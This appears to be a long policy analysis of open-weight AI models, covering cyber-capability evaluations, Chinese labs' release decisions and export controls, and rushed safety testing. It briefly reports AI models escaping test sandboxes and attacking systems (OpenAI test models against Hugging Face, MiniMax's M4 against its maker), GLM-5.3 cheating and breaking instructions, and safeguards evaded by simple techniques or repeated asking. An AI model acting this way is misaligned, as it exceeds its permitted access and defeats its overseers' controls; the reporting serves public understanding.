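David Sacks, the White House adviser who had criticised Anthropic over Fable 5, was among those who warned that scrutiny of open-weight models could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules protect the established firms they were meant to restrain. Axios reported that he also accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model. The charge is easier to judge one measure at a time.

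| Measure | Whom it would burden most | Direct cost to Anthropic | Amodei's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models | Chinese labs and American firms that want cheap models | None | Against |
| Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Chinese labs and Nvidia | None | For |
| Action against large-scale distillation | Chinese labs, and perhaps American developers who learn from rivals' models | Little | For |
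| Mandatory testing of highly capable models | All frontier labs, especially those that publish weights | Delays and possibly a blocked release | For |

Critics said Anthropic wanted the ban, which would have helped the company most directly by taking cheap competitors away from its American customers. A lab that cared only about profit would have supported the ban or kept quiet. Amodei waited three days after the letter to comment, and by then so many companies opposed a ban that objecting carried little political risk, but he still argued against it.

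The charge is more plausible for chips and distillation, because both proposals would slow Anthropic's rivals while barely hurting Anthropic. Chip controls might also leave more hardware for American labs that are short of it. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it loses sales when Washington keeps its chips out of China. Some advocates of open models fear that if the government treats distillation as theft of intellectual property, it could in practice restrict models that their developers built independently. Critics also think Anthropic lacks credibility on copying, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes.

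Mandatory testing would place a real burden on Anthropic. Even after losing its best models for 18 days in June because of a government safety decision, the company was still asking for an aviation-style regulator to screen advanced models before release. In Massachusetts, it endorsed a bill that required independent tests every six months and public reports of the results, and let the state attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Anthropic could have backed that weaker version if it had wanted only to look responsible.

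But equal rules would not affect every lab equally. A delay shared by all frontier labs would do little harm to a leading lab, and the content of the test matters more. Safeguards like those that lowered Muse Spark's risk rating are no longer effective once a model's weights are published, so the same model might pass as a closed product and fail as a download. A sincere regulator would want that result because the download is more dangerous. The result would also leave the most capable models with companies that sell access to them.

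Amodei's proposal would exempt less capable models, "such as those from startups and academia", from all testing. The exemption depends on a model's capabilities, not the size of the company. A university or small firm fine-tuning an ordinary model would be exempt, but a startup would lose the exemption as soon as its model became good enough to compete with Claude. The model could also become dangerous at that point, so the threshold is consistent with both commercial and security motives. The effect would depend heavily on where the government set the threshold, and Amodei's statement gives no number. He left open the possibility that strong open-weight models could pass the tests, and mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make them safer.

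On the whole, the charge of regulatory capture is more accurate about the likely effect of Anthropic's programme than about the company's motive. All three proposals would help Anthropic against at least some competitors, but a company interested only in protection from competitors would have had less reason to oppose the ban or support the stricter Massachusetts bill.

### Do open weights help defenders?

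Nvidia and the other signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They argued that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need similarly capable models that they can run and adapt themselves. More people could also look for weaknesses in an open model and develop safeguards for it.

An incident that month gave the argument some support. Closed OpenAI models under test had escaped from their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts much of the world's open-weight AI. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, other companies' closed models refused to help because the material looked dangerous, so it used open models on its own computers instead.

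Amodei did not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and his main counterexample was biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter discusses hacking but not biological weapons, so it doesn't address this concern. The case for openness is stronger for software, because a company can repair a flaw as soon as someone finds it, although the repair protects people only once they install it.

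Defenders with access to the best closed models get a head start, which AISI tried to measure in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese lab Z.ai and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed ones. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technically minded novice to ones suited to an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before V4-Pro.

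GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro both did worse on long attacks. In "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI therefore estimated that the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's.

The estimate probably understates what open models can do, because AISI did not adapt them for hacking, as an attacker could. The models' safeguards offered little resistance, and when V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers simply asked again. The open models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These lower prices benefit criminal gangs as well as small hospitals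 with no security budget.

These results suggest that keeping the best models closed gives defenders several extra months, but they don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more afterwards. Joshua Saxe, who used to run Meta's tests of hacking ability, told ChinaTalk that AI had so far favoured defenders. He also expected states to train open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi further and turn them into powerful cyberweapons.

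### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model tested both sides' predictions. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, having trained it specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai held back the weights for further safety work and published them on 25 August (noze's *GLM-5.3*).

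On 29 September Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 successes for Mythos Preview. Z.ai had published the weights 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, within AISI's range and sooner than the six to 12 months Amodei had guessed in May.

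Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The comparison favors Anthropic because Claude's protection comes partly from classifiers outside the model, and users can run a downloaded model without such classifiers. Expert attackers could train away GLM-5.3's refusals even if it had scored much better, but the results show that unskilled attackers would also have little trouble getting past its safeguards.

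Anthropic had an obvious interest in warning people about a free competitor shortly before its share sale. The software developer behind jyn.dev acknowledged the financial motive but thought the company was right, and had published a similar warning before Anthropic did. CAISI had already assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The security firm Irregular later recorded some successful multistage attacks but also caught the model breaking instructions, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Although doing so did not help its sales, Anthropic wrote in its analysis that defenders could benefit from GLM-5.3 and that a free model now came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

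Some critics accepted the measurements but objected to the policy conclusion. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argued that open models keep a few companies from concentrating power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). That benefit would remain even if every figure in Anthropic's report were correct, so a government would have to weigh it against the added danger.

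Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disputed how much harm would follow. In early October he pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign of damage. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. If he was right, Anthropic had exaggerated the danger it cited for restricting Mythos.

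Later that month, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which some called "Black October", made Lambert less confident. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he said he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive repairs ahead. He cited an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Finding such a flaw is only one step towards doing harm, because an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site.

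Black October does not settle the argument about openness, because a jump in reported flaws could mean that defenders are finding old mistakes before criminals do, and closed models can find them as well as open ones. Evidence that attackers had used GLM-5.3 to exploit flaws that had no fix yet would support Anthropic's warning much more directly, while the letter would gain support from evidence that small organisations had used the model to find and fix their own flaws first.

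## Chinese labs: open weights as strategy, and Beijing's plans to limit them

The startups that made Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 depend on investors, yet both let anyone download their models. They had good commercial reasons to do so, and the Chinese government had encouraged openness for years. In 2026, however, some Chinese labs began holding back their best models, and the Commerce Ministry drafted export controls that could cover future ones. The holding back began before the government had published any rule, so the labs' decisions have to be explained separately from the government's.

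### What a Chinese lab gains by publishing

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, its director of product, said DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous for a free model and still earn money from its API. In an interview quoted in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), he compared this to making a cake bigger before taking a slice. He thought Americans would not accept an API from a closed Chinese company. Customers who run the weights on their own computers don't have to send their data to China or worry that the supplier will cut them off.

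The strategy has attracted many users. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the largest share of any country. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models that other developers had built from Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba earns nothing directly from Qwen downloads, but Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Qwen's users may go on to buy Alibaba's cloud services, and that attention helps startups find investors and staff.

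Chinese labs also give up less by releasing their weights because they are short of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much compute as the United States, according to a copy of his remarks that Cheung and Wang cite. According to Luong, four American technology companies made at least $350 billion in capital investments in 2025, while China's main cloud providers made less than $40 billion. Another estimate put the Chinese figure as high as $98 billion, which would still be less than a third of the American figure.

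Suppose, using invented figures, that customers want 5 trillion tokens a day from a model that costs $1 per million tokens. A startup whose chips can produce only 1 trillion earns $1 million a day if it keeps the weights closed. If it publishes them, other hosts can serve the remaining 4 trillion, and competition might lower the price to 80 cents. The startup then earns $800,000 a day from its own customers. If it also collects 10% of the other hosts' sales, it earns another $320,000, for a total of $1.12 million.

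A cloud company that could serve all 5 trillion tokens itself would earn $5 million a day from the closed model. If it published the weights and lost half the business to other hosts, it would earn only $2.2 million, even with the same 10% share. The startup could respond to high demand by raising its price, which would make keeping the model closed more profitable than in this example. But many of its foreign customers might never have tried the model if they couldn't download it.

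The 10% figure is invented, but a share of hosts' sales is a real source of income. Webster reports that Moonshot has sought part of the revenue of outside companies that run its models, and that Alibaba later did the same. Chinese labs also sell access through their own APIs and subscriptions to their own apps, and they can start selling before anyone else has the weights. Moonshot and Z.ai each published the weights of their model 11 days after launching it, although Z.ai said it needed the time for safety work.

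Investors have also put a lot of money into the labs. MiniMax raised $619 million by listing its shares in Hong Kong, according to Luong. In October, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, with backing from the technology company Tencent. These sums show that investors expect the labs to become valuable, but not that open models already pay for themselves.

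Chinese labs' low prices put pressure on American labs. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on an index of general ability. Luong gives their average prices as $1.20 and $4.81 per million tokens. Webster suggests that leaders in Beijing may enjoy challenging the expensive American labs while Washington restricts China's chips. Whether the labs themselves set low prices for this reason is less clear. Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that Chinese labs also compete hard on price with one another, and Luong notes that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software.

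### What the state gains

The government helps keep those prices low. According to Luong, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half, and Beijing subsidises customers' use of AI models. These subsidies help closed models as well as open ones, so they don't explain why a lab would publish its weights.

The state has its own reasons to want weights published. Cheung and Wang argue that ministries, banks and the armed forces can run a downloaded model offline, train it on classified data and keep using it whatever its developer does. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a model they can inspect. Open models may also help sell other Chinese technology abroad. An article in Lawfare compares them to the subsidised equipment that Chinese telecoms companies used to enter poorer countries, since the weights are free but users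 still need computers and services to run them.

None of this is an order to publish. ByteDance, one of the most influential Chinese AI companies, does not release the weights of its Doubao models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* quotes an official statement from a July conference in Shanghai that called open source important but asked governments to "respect enterprise's independent choices" about matters such as intellectual property. Labs seem to have decided for themselves to publish, and the government welcomed the decision.

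### Alibaba closes its best models, then reopens them

Alibaba has changed course most often. It published the weights of most of its Qwen models but sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API. In the first half of 2026, it also withheld the weights of the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6, and then those of Qwen 3.7. Webster thinks the reasons are most likely commercial, because Alibaba has enough computers to serve many customers itself and can sell them other cloud services. Chinese press reports from January, summarised by Cheung and Wang, support his view. They describe a dispute between Alibaba's engineers, who wanted to publish all the weights, and its managers, who cared more about API revenue.

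People at Moonshot had similar disagreements. In May, technical staff told a visitor from The Strategist that the research team preferred open models because of what it could build with them, while the marketing team wanted closed ones because they bring in more revenue.

Rising training costs, the most common explanation for closures like Alibaba's, are a factor but do not appear to be the main one. The Strategist cites an April article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, which concluded that Chinese labs would not be able to keep training expensive models and giving them away. If cost were the main reason, the labs with the least money should have closed first, but Alibaba closed its best models while the much smaller Moonshot kept publishing larger and larger ones. In November, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*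 (People's Daily Online, 2026) called the largest open-source model in the world.

Alibaba's position is easier to explain by its potential earnings from a closed model than by its training costs. It resembled the cloud company in the example above, while Moonshot resembled the startup. Training costs may still become the deciding factor later if Moonshot's investors stop paying for models that other companies can host.

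Stock listings explain even less on the current evidence. Alibaba had been listed for years before it withheld a Qwen model, and MiniMax kept releasing open-weight models after its listing. Selling shares does give a company reason to show investors growing revenue, which closed weights can help with. DeepSeek's fundraising could have a similar effect without a listing, since investors who put in $12 billion will want a return.

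Alibaba announced on 19 July that Qwen 3.8 would be open. The Strategist attributed this to a speech two days earlier in which China's leader, Xi Jinping, had called for "open source and openness". But Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the day before the speech and promised to publish it, so a closed Qwen would have had to compete with a free model close to the American frontier. Political pressure and competition probably both affected Alibaba's decision. It released the Qwen 3.8 weights by mid-August but asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue, so it could open the model without giving up all the income from it.

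### MiniMax and DeepSeek cite danger

The reasons for delaying weights changed in December. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reported that MiniMax, DeepSeek and other companies were releasing frontier models in stages, sometimes delaying the weights, to balance innovation and security.

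MiniMax's new model, M4, has 2.7 trillion parameters. The company said that in tests M4 had broken modern encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks, and had found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used code. The model had also combined flaws to escape from its restricted test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, which the company then strengthened. MiniMax removed some abilities from the public version and said it would offer them to a small number of approved research institutions in China.

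Like Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, this warning also advertised the model, and the findings come from the company that made it. But commercial interest doesn't explain the terms of access well. Chinese research institutions are unlikely to be MiniMax's best-paying customers, and foreign companies that would pay to find flaws in their software can't get the full version.

Fear of criminals alone doesn't explain the limit to domestic institutions either, because foreign companies maintain much of the world's software and would need to repair any flaws in it. MiniMax may have been protecting Chinese interests or trying to stay within the government's draft rules. If it publishes M4's weights, the restriction's effectiveness will also depend on whether outsiders can train the missing abilities back into the model.

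DeepSeek published a risk policy at about the same time, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The policy resembles American labs' safety frameworks. Delaying the release of weights would also give DeepSeek more time as the only seller of those models, so how its delays end will be better evidence of its motive than the policy.

### The talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai

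In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law, according to Cheung and Wang. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates the start of the talks to June and adds that the state planning agency took part. No rule had been published at that point, and most accounts of the talks relied on Reuters.

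If these talks began in June, they can't have prompted Alibaba's earlier closures, since the argument over Qwen had reached the press in January. The talks didn't stop Moonshot from publishing K3 on 27 July. Webster says the government could certainly have prevented K3's open release, and infers that officials did not consider it an unacceptable risk. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether anyone in the government had examined the model closely.

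Xi's speech on 17 July did not make clear what the government would do next. The phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 plan, and The Strategist points out that officials use it for data, software tools and chip designs as well as models. Xi also called in the speech for keeping AI secure and controllable.

Webster suggests that Beijing may not need to restrict releases yet, because leading Chinese open models are roughly six months behind the best American ones. If AI causes some new kind of harm, Americans will probably encounter it first, and Chinese officials would then have time to block the next release. A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang a different reason, which is that few people have the computers to run the largest models at a scale that could threaten China. This is less convincing, because an attacker can rent computers or pay a company that hosts an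 open model. Britain's AI Security Institute ran GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks for about $6 each.

### The tiers that analysts expect

Cheung and Wang conclude that Beijing is moving towards "tiered governance", in which the rules become stricter as models become more capable or sensitive. Their clearest example is a proposal that Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, made in May at a discussion organised by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Chen suggested three tiers:

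- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file a notice with the government.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and would be subject to real export controls.
- Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay unpublished, or be released only within a tightly controlled group.

Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of models whose weights nobody could publish, including any that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained to find software flaws, would almost certainly have been on it.

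These were scholars' proposals, and the court's role as host did not make them policy. By late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining similar ideas to the public, which suggests some official interest. In October the government published a text that could be compared with the proposals.

### What the October draft covers

On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The Commerce Ministry explained the AI rules in a set of questions and answers, which the financial news site JRJ reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, by the magazine writer Rong (2026), sets out the technical thresholds.

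| Treatment in the draft | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Export prohibited | Models trained on data the state classes as "core"; high-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work; AI that writes and mutates malicious code |
| Licence required | Models trained on "important" data; the core technology of the largest or most capable models; AI that helps find software flaws |
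| Nearly automatic licence | Publishing AI technology as open source; running a restricted model on a company's own cloud abroad |
| No control | Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers; foreign use through an API, website or app; small versions that run on the user's device |

A model counts as one of the largest or most capable if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's ten best. The compute threshold is nearly seven times the training compute that Luong lists for Qwen3-Max. The ranking condition will cover leading Chinese models however efficiently their developers train them.

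Rong names three models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. Rong expects the first two to escape the controls because they are already public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the controls would apply to it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten, and it also escapes the controls because its weights are public.

Like Chen's tiers, the draft bans some exports and licenses others, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who called the approach "tiered and classified". But the draft is much gentler on frontier models: Chen wanted them to pass a security assessment before their developers published them, while the ministry promises to issue licences for open-source releases almost as soon as companies apply. Companies presumably couldn't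 get a licence at all for technology in the prohibited group, however. If officials decided that a model like the full M4 was a tool for writing malicious code, they could use the ban to keep its weights in China.

The ministry accepted public comments until 15 November and apparently had not issued a final list by early December. However, one part has applied since 16 October. China's Commerce Ministry (2026) requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must identify the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price.

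On 22 October, an account affiliated with CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews.com, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The headline of Stan (2026), *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, implies that the companies received permission, but the announcement requires companies only to register. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro a few weeks later and the Communist Party's newspaper praised the release, so the draft had evidently not stopped Chinese labs from releasing open models.

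### Security or industrial policy?

The ministry gave security as its main reason, warning that criminals or hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure. The bans on exporting such tools fit that explanation. The easy licences for open-source releases fit it less well, because those same groups can download published weights. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) highlighted the awkward case of GLM-5.3, which anyone could already download.

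The draft is better designed to stop foreigners from buying Chinese technology outright. Rong traces the draft partly to Manus, a Chinese startup that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus said in August that the deal was over. Under the registration rule, the ministry would learn of a similar deal in advance. Cui Fan, an economist quoted by Global Times, said the export list protects China's "economic and technological rights and interests".

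A government can therefore have economic motives of its own when it cites security. The Commerce Ministry also consulted the main companies before it published the draft, according to JRJ. Those companies wanted to keep selling abroad, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that excluding APIs and apps could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding internationally. The draft doesn't show how much of the leniency came from the companies and how much from the government's wish for influence abroad.

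### Whose decision it was

US limits and China's draft cover mostly different activities. In June, the US Commerce Department treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 through Anthropic's own computers as an export. China's draft excludes that kind of use and covers transfers of the technology itself. Cheung and Wang note that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

In both China and the United States, companies made the first decisions to withhold model weights. Alibaba withheld Qwen 3.7's weights for much the same commercial reasons that probably led Meta to withhold Muse Spark's, although Meta could also cite a safety report. The clearest case of a government taking a model away from customers comes from the United States. No public evidence shows that Beijing has forbidden a Chinese lab to publish a particular model.

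That difference is weaker evidence of Chinese restraint than it seems. Anthropic published its objections to the June order within hours, and one of its customers sued. A Chinese lab that received a private warning would be much less free to mention it, and the public might see only a delay that the company attributed to its own caution. MiniMax and DeepSeek announced their limits after months of official talks and a draft that banned some of the abilities MiniMax was holding back. Both may have decided freely, but outsiders are less likely to find out than they were with Anthropic.

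## How rivals' launches affect release dates and safety testing

A lab can also release a model earlier than planned because a rival has launched one or is about to. A frontier model earns most in its first months, so a lab can make more money by releasing it sooner. A lab can't train a new model in the week after a rival's launch, but it can spend less time testing and refining one it has already trained before selling it. Six episodes between 2022 and 2026 help to show whether labs have done this. Employees described the pressure in some of them, and outsiders inferred it in others from dates that fell close together.

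### Google after ChatGPT

Google had pioneered much of the research behind ChatGPT but had no comparable product for the public when OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022. Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December. According to Quartz, Google gave its team 100 days to build a competitor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten reviews of possible harms, and that staff at Meta were urging their own company to speed up approvals.

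The fullest account is Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprinted Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. Google scored its products' readiness in several categories. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told reviewers in December that some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but 80 or 85% on fairness might be enough for a launch.

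In February an employee wrote in an internal group that Google's chatbot, Bard, was "worse than useless: please do not launch", and nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed the message. The next month members of Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said Gennai overruled them. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided to go ahead. Google then released Bard to the public, calling it an "experiment".

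This is the clearest of the six cases, because people inside Google named the rival and described how the standard for release changed. But the dangers were modest compared with those of later models. Testers complained of bad advice about scuba diving and landing a plane, and some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, saw some good in the pressure from OpenAI. Another former employee recalled that before the code red, even Google's engineers had struggled to get access to its most advanced models.

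### One week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference (Fortune, 2024). The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted to upstage Google, but this is only an inference. The accounts from inside OpenAI are instead about its leaders fixing the date before the safety tests began.

Members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol to meet the launch date, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing started, and the testers compressed the evaluations into a single week. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates.

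A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests. He said his colleagues had rehearsed for weeks beforehand and had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars booking human evaluators in several cities. But afterwards, he said, they told one another, "Let's not do it again." A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

The same employee said the team had agreed with management in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, and it suggests that OpenAI would have kept the launch date even after a bad result.

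### DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. Eight days later, Sam Altman called it impressive in a post, promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models, and added, "We will pull up some releases." Chief executives rarely admit so plainly that a rival has changed their schedule. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* reproduces the post.

OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, three days after that post, but it had planned the release before DeepSeek's R1 came out. On 17 January, Altman wrote that o3-mini was about "a couple of weeks" away, and it arrived exactly two weeks later. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* reports that in the same message he thanked outside researchers for testing the model's safety and said that OpenAI had settled on a final version. Altman may have brought other releases forward,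 but he did not say which ones.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers for safety testing from months to days. Many outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but all of this coverage relies on the Financial Times report. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats the comparison with GPT-4, which testers had for six months, and the word "reckless" in its headline comes from a current tester.

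GPT-4o had already gone through its tests in a week the year before, so the change was less sudden than the headlines suggested. Whether a few days are enough depends on the tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes automated "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives", which can include attempts by human experts to misuse the model and studies in a biology laboratory. Many automated tests can be finished in days, but a laboratory study takes much longer. So an AI lab that automates its tests can shorten them without missing anything, up to a point.

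*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), another summary of the report, adds that insiders also complained that the process had become less thorough and had fewer resources. Automation doesn't answer those complaints. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) notes that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same week without a safety report because, the company said, it was not a frontier model.

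### The code red and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it outperformed OpenAI's best models on a number of tests. On 1 December Altman declared a code red. He told staff in a memo that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and that OpenAI would delay other projects, including advertising, to improve it, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI was putting off new income to protect its lead among users. Ten days later it released GPT-5.2, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

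OpenAI denied that this was a response to Google. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn (2025), *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Test customers had been using the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have largely finished it before Altman wrote the memo. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reported the same denial, with the explanation that OpenAI develops several releases at once.

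Press reports before the launch said instead that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the date up because of its competitors. Some employees reportedly asked to delay the release so they could improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

Both accounts could be true. OpenAI can't have developed GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, but it could still have moved the launch by a week or two, which Simo's wording doesn't rule out. The employees' reported request was about product quality, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI cut safety tests. The memo was also less unusual than it seemed. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company used "code red" whenever it wanted staff to drop lesser tasks and concentrate on one goal.

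### Minutes apart

Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* that OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, minutes after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6. The Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) observed that both companies presented their models as useful well beyond coding, so they were competing for the same customers.

A gap of minutes suggests that at least one company was watching the other. It is weak evidence about testing, because both must already have had a finished model and a written announcement. Both may also have picked that week because they had bought advertisements for the Super Bowl, which was three days later.

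### Flagship releases, February 2025 to April 2026

A longer list of dates can show whether such episodes were typical. In the table below, a flagship is each new version of the model that a company presented as its best for general use or for programming. The table leaves out GPT-4.1 and other secondary models, as well as Mythos Preview, which was never on general sale.

| Release | Model | Time since the company's previous flagship | Days to the nearest rival flagship |
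|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro (Google) | – | 19 |
| 24 February | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | – | 3 |
| 27 February | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | – | 3 |
| 25 March | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 48 days | 22 |
| 16 April | o3 (OpenAI) | 48 days | 22 |
| 22 May | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 87 days | 36 |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 75 days | 2 |
| 7 August | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 113 days | 2 |
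| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 55 days | 44 |
| 12 November | GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 97 days | 6 |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 238 days | 6 |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 56 days | 6 |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 29 days | 17 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 73 days | 0 |
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 56 days | 0 |
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | About 3 months | – |
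| March | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 1–2 months | – |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 70 days | 7 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 1–2 months | 7 |

Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) noted the one-week gap between the last two releases in the table. The table stops there because release dates after the spring are much harder to attribute to rivals. From June the US government helped decide when Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 reached customers, and some labs later held models back because of their own safety concerns.

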